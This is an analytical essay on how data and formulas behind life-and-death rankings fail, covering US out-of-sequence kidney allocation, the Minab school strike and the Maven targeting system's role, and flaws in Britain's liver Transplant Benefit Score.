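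Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise treated a characteristic unevenly. Some counted waiting time only from about five years, having heard from the interviewer that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. One saw no real difference between having one dependant and having two, because a child losing a parent was terrible in either case. Others thought dependants mattered only if they were young. A formula like MELD adds points for each characteristic regardless of the others, so it cannot reflect that last view unless somebody adds an exception. Four participants changed their minds about a characteristic during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgments. Many liked the idea of weighting each characteristic but could not say what the weights should be.

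Keswani and colleagues conclude that the simple models in common use do not capture how people reason about allocating kidneys. They did not train a model on the interviews, so the study does not show that software would predict people's choices badly. They acknowledge that more complex models might predict better but would be harder to inspect. It also isn't clear that an allocation rule should copy anyone's private reasoning. Patients need a rule that stays consistent over time and that somebody can defend to them, and a person who changes their mind within an hour cannot provide one. The disagreement over dependants and crime looks like a harder problem, because even with a perfect model of each participant, the committee would still have to choose between their conflicting views.

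Thirteen of the 20 participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted it used cautiously with substantial human oversight. Some would let it filter patients by criteria people had already set, or carry out a strategy experts had chosen. Some hoped it would be more impartial than they were. Others worried about errors, bias against marginalised groups and a lack of empathy, and several insisted that a person make the final decision. One participant looked forward to doing what the computer said "and not have to feel regret or guilt about it". A reviewer who wanted the software for that reason would probably reject few of its recommendations. Twenty interviews can show the range of opinion, but not how common each view is.

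### The surgeon who accepts or declines

Surgeons constantly depart from the ranking by declining a kidney for the patient at the top of the list. Martinez and colleagues counted an average of 105 refusals for each acceptance, but a minority of unpopular kidneys probably accounts for most of the refusals. Pollack and colleagues tested their models on 21,574 kidneys, leaving out donors whose records showed any out-of-sequence placement. Of these kidneys, 65.5% were accepted for a patient among the first 100 on the list. About two thirds of the 7,447 that took longer had a KDPI below 85%, so a score in that range does not guarantee a quick acceptance.

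In 2023 hospitals transplanted a little over 70% of the kidneys that procurement organisations recovered. Pollack and colleagues write that many of the rest were probably usable when recovered but deteriorated during the search for a hospital that would accept them. Some kidneys turn out to be diseased or damaged, and the review is meant to reject those. The overall rate of non-use does not show how many kidneys fall into each group.

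Yu and colleagues cite earlier research finding that how far down the list a kidney went before someone accepted it did not predict how well it worked afterwards. This is some evidence against judging a kidney by other surgeons' refusals, even a long string of them. The evidence is limited because nobody can observe how the kidneys that everyone refused would have performed.

Surgeons can also pass over one of their own patients in favour of another. *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions* tests whether they do this when the higher-ranked patient would benefit from waiting for a better kidney and the lower-ranked one needs a transplant now. In such cases the surgeon may know something that isn't reflected in the ranking, but the patient who is passed over may still want to know why.

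### The procurement organisation that leaves the list

In out-of-sequence allocation, the procurement organisation stops working down the match run and offers the kidney to a hospital it expects to accept. That hospital can give it to any of its patients. The hospitals it skipped may never learn that a kidney was available.

Yu and colleagues found 328 such transplants in 2020 and 4,595 in 2024, when they made up 22.6% of US kidney transplants from deceased donors. The figure from He and colleagues is 20.2% for the year to October 2024. The periods differ, and Yu and colleagues also counted cases in which staff recorded the reason only as free text, using words such as "expedited" or "aggressive".

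Procurement organisations also began to depart from the list's order much earlier. In 2020 the first out-of-sequence code typically appeared at patient number 466, and in 2024 at number 29. This was probably in part because regulators began judging procurement organisations partly by how many of the organs they recovered were transplanted, and because the 2021 system made allocation more complicated.

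The usual defence of the practice is that it rescues kidneys nobody wants. To test this, Yu and colleagues looked at 4,313 donors who had one kidney placed in sequence and the other out of sequence. Two kidneys from the same donor should be of similar quality, so poor quality should not often explain why only one was placed out of sequence. The kidneys placed in sequence typically went to the ninth patient on the list. The table compares the recipients and journeys of the two groups.

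| | In sequence | Out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Median years on dialysis, among those who had started it | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Transplanted before needing dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| College degree | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| Asian | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| Male | 56.9% | 66.1% |
| Median hours in cold storage | 19.4 | 24.1 |
| Median distance travelled (nautical miles) | 122 | 164 |

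The patients who received these kidneys had on average waited less and were better off. Some of this difference would appear whenever a kidney went far down the list. The list is ordered mainly by waiting time, so patients further down have usually spent less time on dialysis, and patients who join before they need dialysis may well be more likely to have private insurance. The comparison therefore shows who received the kidneys, but not whether the patients who were passed over would have accepted them. The stronger complaint is that many of those patients never had the chance to accept or decline.

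The data support the efficiency argument even less. If the aim is to place a kidney quickly, the obvious hospital to call is the one that has just accepted the other kidney from the same donor. Only 14% of the out-of-sequence kidneys went there, and those that went elsewhere travelled nearly twice as far. Yu and colleagues allow that a hospital may not want to take a risk on the same donor twice. The registry also lacks information on damage to individual kidneys. There may be some such difference between the two kidneys, since 58% of the out-of-sequence kidneys were right kidneys, which have a shorter vein and which surgeons often find harder to implant. The figure would be about 50% if left and right kidneys were equally likely to be allocated out of sequence, so this could explain only a small part of the pattern.

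Patients and their kidneys survived about equally well in the two groups. This is reassuring for the recipients, but it does not show that leaving the list saved any organs. Yu (2026), in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*, suggests that established relationships between particular procurement organisations and hospitals may play a part. Joel Adler, a transplant surgeon who worked on the study, described the practice in the same interview as an informal workaround by organisations under conflicting pressures. He also said there was "very little debate" that some kind of rescue pathway is necessary.

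### Whether leaving the list saves kidneys

HRSA says the evidence does not support the claim that out-of-sequence allocation reduces the non-use of organs. HRSA's *Staying Compliant* notes that non-use rose along with out-of-sequence allocation, and that the organisations with the highest rates of one tend to have high rates of the other. This is weak evidence that out-of-sequence allocation causes non-use, because an organisation that recovers more marginal kidneys would probably discard more of them and also try harder to place them outside the usual sequence.

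According to He and colleagues, the out-of-sequence share fell from 20.2% to 16.8% in the year to October 2025, and hospitals used a larger share of kidneys from every donor group in the study. The new KDPI formula and tighter federal oversight arrived at about the same time, so nobody can say what each contributed. Still, a moderate cut in out-of-sequence allocation did not bring the rise in wasted kidneys that defenders of the practice might have predicted.

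The case for some faster route remains plausible. *Fixing a Mismatch* argues that rules could give older local patients priority for older kidneys, so that a surgeon could transplant one promptly without breaking the sequence. The Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Advancements in Action* credits a revised expedited pathway with a 7% reduction in non-use, apparently without bypassing allocation policy. This early case-study result would need a proper comparison group to be strong evidence. Any such pathway also depends on identifying the at-risk kidneys early, which Pollack and colleagues built their models to do.

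### What US rules now allow

In February 2025 the US health secretary directed the OPTN to tighten its definitions and bring its members into compliance (OPTN, 2025). In a letter of 30 May, HRSA described out-of-sequence allocation as failing to comply with federal regulations and OPTN policy (HRSA, 2025). By that description, about a fifth of kidney transplants in 2024 broke the rules.

HRSA tells procurement organisations to follow the match run unless they have an approved variance (official permission to depart from it), and it states in its notice that no variance for expedited placement is approved. The regulations also have a "wastage" provision, which lets an organ go to someone other than the patient for whom a hospital accepted it, but only transplant hospitals may use this provision.

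Policy 5.4.G sets out a framework for approved exceptions, under which a procurement organisation can use a special protocol for organs that might otherwise go to waste. The protocol must say which organs and patients qualify, when staff may use it and what each party has to do. According to OPTN (2025), the board extended the framework to 31 December 2026, but the board must still approve each protocol, and each must have a time limit and be published.

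A working group has also been designing a standard expedited pathway for kidneys. One idea, which OPTN described in January 2026 as still conceptual, would let several hospitals evaluate a hard-to-place kidney at once. If more than one accepted it, the match run would still determine who received it. This would save time without letting procurement staff choose the recipient. By April the group had criteria for which kidneys might qualify, but parts of its work were on hold, according to OPTN (2026).

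The group also found that the network had no consistent definition of an offer, and drafted one that requires an electronic, time-stamped record for a named donor and patient. This would make it much easier to see whom an organisation had skipped. The board was due to discuss the resulting policy in August, before a vote on sending it for public comment in September, according to the agenda in OPTN (2026).

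Enforcement has moved faster than the new pathway. In August 2025 the health department launched a public dashboard of out-of-sequence allocation. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* reports a rate of 15.2% across all organs that June, compared with 19% for 2024. HRSA also prepares a compliance report on each procurement organisation. In January 2026 the agency that runs Medicare proposed new conditions for these organisations, and Hall Render's *Proposed OPO Rule Signals Broad Operational and Compliance Changes* (2026) lists out-of-sequence allocation among the agency's concerns. Without an approved protocol, a coordinator must keep calling hospitals in order, even when the kidney is ageing and many hospitals have refused it.

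## Checking the data behind a target, and the school strike in Minab

A commander who approves a target usually relies on a database entry that someone else wrote, sometimes many years earlier. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, a US strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary US military inquiry had found that officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, created the strike's coordinates from old data that still listed the school as a military target. The Pentagon has not published the full inquiry, so most of the evidence about what the military did comes from officials speaking anonymously.

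### How a school stayed on the target list

The building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). Between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off from the base, and satellite images show that the watchtowers near it disappeared and three public entrances opened. Workers painted a sports field on the asphalt and painted the walls blue and pink. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list, may have been mistaken* dates the wall separating it from the base to 2015 and reports that a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the base remained in use less than 100 yards away.

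In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Others reviewed the site several times in later years, but nobody updated the database. Two dozen Democratic senators described these events, based on press reports, in a July letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026). One of them, Kaine (2026), wrote separately that the military had kept revalidating the school as a target.

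The imagery behind the strike was seven years old, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. If so, it dated from about 2019, recent enough to show the wall, the entrances and the play area. Its age therefore cannot fully explain the mistake. Either nobody compared the imagery with the label in the database, or somebody did and failed to recognise a school.

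The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to MIDB. Outdated target data was already a problem in the mid-2010s, when some of the military's data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, criticised long-standing weaknesses in the system.

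Each entry has an agency responsible for keeping it current. Someone familiar with the process told the Post that the one responsible for this site was probably either Central Command's intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs the database. The source may not have known which. But if the officers planning the strike were also unsure, each organisation could have assumed the other had checked.

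In the last weeks before the war, Pentagon leaders pressed for more targets. Analysts had time to update only the most urgent entries, such as missile launchers and aircraft that could threaten US forces, and many others still had old information when the war began. Both MIDB and MARS displayed warnings that the Iranian entries needed updating before use. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, recounts that CNN reported this in July. Two of CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", and a later CNN article, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen), quotes them again. Satellite images from December 2025 showed people apparently playing in the school's yard.

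The war began on a school day, and the provincial governor said the school was attacked at about 10:45, roughly an hour after the bombing of Iran started. Just Security describes three hits on the compound. After the first, the head teacher reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and telephoned parents, and the second missile struck that room. A father whose two sons died in the attack told the Post that he had come to collect them and was outside the front door at about 11:20 when a missile hit the school, and that two more blasts followed within seconds. These accounts disagree about the timing, and only a full investigation is likely to settle it.

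### The death toll and the inquiries

Published death tolls range from about 156 to 182. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* gives a count based on the names and ages of the dead, which the group spent months collecting from public sources. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) describes the findings that a UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September, along with a count by Minab's prosecutor. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (YAC News, 2026) gives a slightly different figure for the mission's count.

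| Who gave the figure | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, quoted by Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian officials, quoted by The New York Times | At least 175 | Most |
| UN and Iranian officials, quoted by Livingstone | At least 168 | More than 100 under the age of 12 |
| Minab's prosecutor, quoted by Shalev | 156 | 120 |
| Airwars | 157 | 123 |
| UN mission | 157 according to Shalev and EconoTimes; at least 156 according to YAC News | 123 |

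The most detailed counts are the lowest. The prosecutor listed 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician, which adds up to 155, so even that count has a small gap. Some reports give 168 as the total and others as the number of children, and somebody may have confused the two. The best available figure is 157, because it comes from a count by name, which is the easiest kind for others to check. The UN mission and Airwars reached the same total and the same number of children, but the mission may have used the Airwars list, in which case its figures don't independently confirm those from Airwars.

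The US military knew early on that it was probably responsible. Within a week, according to Cohen, analysts had finished the first two stages of the standard damage assessment, which pointed to a US strike. The third stage, a review of all the relevant imagery and intelligence that is usually done by the DIA, had not begun by early July. In April, a general from outside Central Command submitted the findings of a separate investigation, and Central Command held on to them.

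A US official told CNN that this investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the delay arose because the failures went back years. CNN's other sources suspected that leaders wanted to avoid embarrassment. A year earlier, the DIA had contradicted the president's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites, and the agency's director later lost the job. Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interviews with those involved in the strike, so commanders who were still attacking Iran could not use them to avoid a similar mistake.

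Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with a US missile. He also said the school stood on an "active IRGC cruise missile base", according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026). Experts told the Post that being next to a base, or even inside one, does not make a school a legitimate target. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

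### Whether AI was to blame

Officials briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they blamed on ordinary human error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) includes an explanation from former officers. They said the base was a fixed site that planners would have chosen in advance from a list built up over decades, whereas the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets.

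This account is right only if the school was on the list before the Maven Smart System was involved and Maven had no real influence on the decision to strike it. The first condition probably holds, since the site was already classified as a naval facility when the analyst questioned it in 2019. The second is much less certain because, according to the Post, Maven suggested targets for the campaign, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. An old entry can stay in a database for years without leading to a strike, so something or someone had to move this one into the first day's strikes.

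Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made this error, because a simple internet search could have found the school. That would be true of software that someone had set up to look for schools near targets. Maven already drew on open sources, but the school was still on the target list when the war began.

Bloomberg gave a different account in September, based on officials familiar with the unpublished inquiry. According to Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, the inquiry identified failures including outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. EconoTimes says Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Bloomberg's account is probably a better guide to the inquiry's conclusions than the March reports, which appeared less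 than two weeks after the strike, but it also relies on anonymous officials.

Even if Maven recommended the school, its users may not have relied on it too much. Overreliance helped cause the strike only if people checked the site less carefully because Maven proposed it, or if Maven promoted a site that planners would otherwise have left alone. Maven's records could help settle this if they show who opened the site's underlying entry and what they looked at. A comparison with targets that planners picked without Maven could also help. If those targets were checked just as little, haste would explain the strike better than trust in AI.

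The Pentagon maintains that Maven does not select targets independently, and David Petraeus, a retired general, has said that a human probably made the final decision. Both statements can be true of a strike in which a person approved the software's recommendation without checking it, so they do little to show that the software was not at fault.

Defense One (2026) argues instead that speed was to blame, because Maven let the military generate and select targets faster than people could validate them. This explanation could hold even if nobody trusted the AI, as long as slower tools would have delayed a low-priority entry like the one for Minab. That seems plausible, but CNN's sources attribute the rush to pressure from Pentagon leaders, who might have rushed targeting with slower tools too.

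Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, argues in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) that the fault lies with the military's badly flawed process for choosing targets, and that putting AI into it makes good design more urgent. Crootof also does not think that adding a human reviewer solves the problem. In 1988, the combat system of the USS Vincennes marked an Iranian airliner with the icon of a fighter jet. The crew had contrary data, including the fact that a fighter is half the size of an airliner, but shot the plane down and killed 290 people.

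Crootof's second charge is that the Pentagon dismantled the safeguards that might have prevented the strike. In 2022 it adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, then hired about 166 people to carry it out. Under Pete Hegseth, the current defence secretary, it scrapped the policies and eliminated the posts. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that the cuts removed about 90% of the staff, some of whom had helped to compile lists of places that forces must not strike, including schools. Air Force Times reports that Central Command's civilian-casualty team shrank from ten people to one.

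Crootof also disputes that such safeguards make an army less effective. A study of more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan, and that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. This is evidence against the idea that protecting civilians must make missions less successful. It doesn't prove that the safeguards helped the missions, because better intelligence could have both reduced civilian harm and made the missions more successful.

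The argument about staff cuts depends on someone in the lost posts having looked at Minab and had the standing to get it removed. One reason to doubt this is that the database was wrong for years before the cuts, including when the safeguards were in force. But a team working on the no-strike list could have added the school without waiting for anyone to correct the target database, and ten people preparing for a war would have had a better chance of doing so than one. The charge that the process was flawed is better supported. If CNN's sources are right, commanders chose to bypass the military's own warning system, which is a failure of process whether or not AI played a part.

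Several facts that would decide between these accounts have not been published. Nobody outside the military knows who approved the target, when the entry was added to the plan for the first day, or whether Maven promoted it. It is also unclear which warnings the approver saw and whether anyone vetted the target.

### Why another approval would not have helped

Suppose that a commander sees only the database entry, which gives a location and the label "naval base". The entry for a real naval base looks just the same. However long the commander studies it, the chance of a refusal cannot depend on what is actually there:

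P(refusal, if the site is now a school) = P(refusal, if the site is still a naval base)

In a hypothetical example, a list has 1,000 entries labelled as military sites, and 10 of the labels are wrong. A suspicious commander who refuses 10% of the entries without further information will, on average, stop one wrong strike and 99 sound ones. Adding a second or third signature has the same weakness if the signers see only the same entry.

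Now suppose an analyst compares each entry with a new satellite image, recognises 8 of the 10 wrong labels and wrongly doubts 5% of the correct ones. The analyst holds back about 58 entries, and 8 of them (14%) are wrong. The analyst gets this result because the image adds information, and need not be any more sceptical than the commander.

Unlike someone who sees only the label, the commanders responsible for Minab also had warnings that the data was old. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes these warnings as part of the platform used to develop targets. Such a warning cannot distinguish a school from a base, but it can show where mistakes are likely. If 200 of the 1,000 entries were out of date and contained 9 of the 10 errors, holding back all 200 would prevent nine wrong strikes and delay 191 sound ones.

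Automation bias is a poor description of the commanders' response to the warnings, because they overrode the software's advice to be cautious. They may still have relied too much on the database. Training them to distrust machines could have made things worse if it had taught them to ignore alerts.

### Checks that could have caught the error

The simplest check is the date of the evidence. An entry needs to show when someone last photographed the site and when someone last compared the photograph with the label. The date of the last review is not enough, because a reviewer who approves an old entry without new evidence makes it look up to date. A rule against using images more than a year old would have forced planners to get a new picture of Minab, and by December 2025 one would have shown people in the yard.

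A date limit works only if commanders cannot strike a target whose entry has expired. Analysts were probably right to refresh the missile launchers first, because those move and can kill US troops. But that did not justify striking the remaining targets on old information. A fixed building will usually still be there a few days later. A delay could lose the advantage of surprise, since people and equipment can leave a base once a war starts. That is a reason to begin checking important bases earlier, and to accept that some will have to wait.

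Planners also need a second source that does not derive from the first. If a DIA entry says that a building is military and Central Command copies its coordinates from that entry, the two records amount to one source. Officers are supposed to check older DIA data against satellite imagery from a separate agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Nobody made such a check in 1999, when the CIA wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting strike killed three Chinese citizens. The approver should therefore be able to see who checked a site, when, and against what.

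An analyst's doubt should reach the people who plan strikes, whichever tool the analyst uses. It would be enough for a note like the one from 2019 to put an entry in the official database on hold until a named person resolved the question. Analysts wouldn't all need the power to change the entry themselves. Too many holds would create a backlog, so the military would also need staff to clear them. Kaine asked the Pentagon in July what formal procedures exist for reporting an analyst's concerns about a target and for reviewing the target afterwards.

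Open maps offer an easy additional check. The play area was on Google Earth, and a search of Iranian business listings also turned up the school. The Decoder describes a proposal to compare targets automatically with services such as Google Maps and flag any anomalies for a person to review. A map can be wrong, and an enemy who knew about the check could mark a barracks as a school. If a map shows a school at a target, an analyst should therefore look more closely, but the target should not be removed automatically. Finding no school on the map proves very little, because many schools are missing from public maps.

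All these checks belong in target vetting, which US doctrine leaves optional. The Decoder recounts that a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. If vetting were compulsory, no target could be approved without it. The rule would have to cover old targets as well as new ones, because older entries may not have been vetted again before the war, according to people familiar with the process who spoke to the Post.

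Even a compulsory check does little good if nobody competent has time to do it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, called targeting a moribund career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism. He recalled struggling to fill targeting posts as early as 2017, but said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

### What Central Command changed

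After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, Central Command also added more open-source information and tightened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

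These changes address the right problem because they add information that the old entry lacked. Software can also compare thousands of sites with recent images and maps far faster than a small staff can. However, the changes also give analysts another machine to defer to. If analysts come to treat an unflagged site as one that has passed inspection, they will make an omission error whenever the software misses a school.

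Suppose that, in the invented list of 1,000 entries, the analysts and the software would each catch 8 of the 10 wrong labels, that their mistakes are independent, and that an objection from either one stops the strike. Each misses 20% of the errors, so together they miss 4% and catch an average of 9.6 out of 10. But if the analysts stop examining sites that the software has not flagged, they can catch at most 8, the same number they caught without the software. If they also dismiss some of its correct flags, they will catch fewer.

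If the software and the analysts used the same old image, their mistakes would not be independent. A sensible arrangement would have analysts inspect some or all of the unflagged sites without knowing the software's result. This takes time, and one reason to use the software is to save time.

Central Command would also need to know how often Maven mistakes a civilian building for a military one. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. Those figures are old and concern object recognition in general, so they are weak evidence of how well the current version recognises a school, but they are a good reason to measure its performance before anyone treats its output as reassurance.

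It is unclear whether a flagged target must now wait until someone resolves the flag. If a commander in a hurry can dismiss the new alerts as easily as the old ones, better detection will not be enough. Maven also cannot correct the official database. This keeps software errors out of the permanent record, but an analyst who agrees with a flag still has to get the entry changed. The analyst who recognised the school in 2019 did not get its entry changed.

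## Checking the formula behind a ranking, and the British liver score

A formula can rank patients badly even when every record it uses is correct. Since March 2018, a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score has determined who gets the first offer of many donated livers in Britain. For more than four years it gave some cancer patients implausibly low priority. It also favours older patients over younger ones who are just as ill, which seems to conflict with its aim of gaining the most years of life from each liver.

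### How the score works

Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose a patient largely by need. In 2013 NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that runs organ allocation, set up a working group to compare alternatives. The British Liver Trust, a charity, describes three possible goals. Ranking by need puts the sickest patients first, and ranking by utility favours those who would live longest after a transplant. The group recommended the third, ranking by benefit, which favours those whose lives a transplant would extend the most.

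Statisticians built two models from registry records, as described by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. One predicts how long a patient will survive without a transplant. The other predicts how long the same patient will survive with the liver on offer. The score is the difference, counted over five years:

score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

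The patient with the highest score comes first on the match run. The score measures a difference in survival time, though public explanations often describe it as a difference in the chance of being alive after five years. A patient who would die within a month without a transplant therefore scores higher than a similar patient who would die after four years.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor, down from 21 and seven in the original version. For every patient, the formula uses age, type of disease, year of registration, whether the patient is in hospital, past abdominal surgery, fluid in the abdomen, kidney support and five blood tests. For patients with liver cancer, it adds hepatitis C, the number and size of the tumours, and the level of a protein called AFP. The donor facts are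 age, cause of death, diabetes, type of donor, blood-group match and whether surgeons could split the liver between two patients.

The score applies only to livers from donors who died of brain injury, and only after emergencies and some other priority cases. A random rule then sends 90% of these livers to patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, who are ranked by the score. The other 10% go to patients with "variant syndromes", whose risk of death understates how badly they need a transplant. These patients are ranked by waiting time. When a donor's heart has stopped before death, the liver goes to a nearby centre, where doctors choose the recipient.

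### What the five-year limit does

The developers limited the score to five years of survival because longer follow-up data was not readily available. Suppose two patients would each live one year without a transplant. With a transplant, one would live 15 years and the other 45, a gain of 14 years for the first and 44 for the second. Because the score excludes survival after year five, it counts a gain of four years for each patient, and they tie.

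The limit alone produces only tied scores. Younger patients rank lower because the first model also predicts they will survive longer without a transplant. If the second patient would live two years without a transplant instead of one, their gain in the score drops to three years and the first patient ranks higher, although a transplant would give the second patient 43 extra years.

To test how large this effect is, researchers combined the records of 1,808 patients assessed at the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh with synthetic data. They compared two age groups that were equally ill according to UKELD, an older British measure of liver disease severity.

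| Median prediction | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Survival with a transplant, up to five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The predictions with a transplant differ by only 26 days, so nearly all of the gap in scores comes from the predictions without one. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the second model gives most groups about 4.5 years out of a possible five, because about 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant. The score subtracts the prediction without a transplant from this nearly constant figure, so in effect it ranks patients by need. Yet the main argument for the new score was that it would account for survival after the transplant.

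Ranking by need is a reasonable goal, and older patients may die sooner than younger ones with the same test results. The Edinburgh researchers note that after the scheme began, death rates evened out across ages as livers shifted from younger to older patients. This suggests older patients had been at greater risk under the old system, and is probably the best argument for how the score treats age.

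But the size of the gap is hard to believe. Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer before they were ill enough to join the waiting list, while many younger patients had to become critically ill first. The researchers also suspect that biases in the waiting-list records distort the predictions. For example, the records can't show how long a patient who got an early transplant would have lived without it. If doctors under the old system often gave transplants to young patients who were about to die, the records of those who stayed on the list could make young patients as a group seem more likely to survive without a transplant than they were.

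According to Narayanan and colleagues, a patient group warned the scheme's designers in 2015, three years before the launch, that a five-year cap would underestimate what younger patients gain. Allen and colleagues discussed the cap in 2024 but did not mention this effect.

A longer limit would help younger patients, but predictions become less certain the further ahead they go. It would also leave fewer livers for older patients, and more people might die waiting. Data can't settle whether 44 extra years for one person should count three times as much as 14 for another, so someone would have to decide.

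### How cancer came to lengthen predicted survival

The clearest fault concerned patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) added this cancer to the records of simulated patients with chronic liver disease. This increased the formula's prediction of how long they would live without a transplant. A small tumour multiplied predicted survival by 2.08, several tumours by 2.07, and a large one by 1.49.

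Suppose a patient's predicted survival is one year without a transplant and 4.5 years with one, a gain of 3.5 years. A small tumour raises the predicted survival without a transplant to about 2.1 years. If the prediction with a transplant stays the same, the gain falls to about 2.4 years, and the patient drops down the list because they have cancer as well as liver disease.

Patients with cancer rarely got livers through the score in its first three years. They were 58% more likely (95% confidence interval 22% to 106%) than patients with liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated.

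Narayanan and colleagues trace the error to separate models for patients with and without cancer, built from different data sources. The cancer patients in the data may have been younger or otherwise healthier. Each model could look sensible by itself, so someone reading the weights would see nothing wrong. The error appeared only when the same patient moved from one model to the other.

Some surgeons defended the score in a reply to the letter, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023). According to a reader's comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, the surgeons argued that young cancer patients have more stable livers and fare badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. An analysis of US data, *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma*, found that patients without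 this cancer were likely to gain more from a transplant because their livers worked less well.

These are good reasons for cancer patients to rank lower on average, but they do not explain why adding a tumour should increase a patient's predicted survival when liver function is unchanged. NHSBT recalculated the formula in October 2022, five months before the letter appeared, to correct the bias. In April 2025, seven patient groups were still asking whether the correction had worked, in a joint statement published as PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025).

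### The press investigations and the official reply

The age gap in waiting times became widely known in 2023. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* summarises figures reported by the BBC. Before the score, patients aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. The gap then grew to more than 200 days. The BBC also reported a gap of 156 days for "younger people", which probably refers to a wider age group.

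Any scheme that puts the sickest first makes healthier patients wait, so a longer wait does not prove unfairness. But waiting causes suffering that the score does not count. Patients who contributed to the joint statement described giving up work, and one had an itch so constant that they could hardly sleep.

Narayanan and colleagues recount a November 2023 Financial Times story about Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis. Meredith learned of the score by accident. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and the health service repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand it. Doctors could not override the score, and patients could not appeal. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

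NHSBT replied that it was wrong to say nobody under 40 could get a liver through the score. Over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score and another 285 by other routes. These numbers refute the claim, but they don't show that young patients had a fair chance, because NHSBT did not say how many were waiting or how ill they were.

The share of these young recipients who got their liver through the score, a third, is close to the share for all transplants in the scheme, so little can be concluded from it. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* records 6,623 liver transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years. Of these, 2,389, or 36%, came from offers to patients ranked by the score, though the total includes children and emergencies.

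NHSBT's stronger defence is that fewer people died waiting. Allen and colleagues found a statistically significant fall in waiting-list deaths in the scheme's first two years, and survival after transplants was no worse. The longer record is less impressive. In the three years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Under the scheme, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The pandemic may account for some of the bad years.

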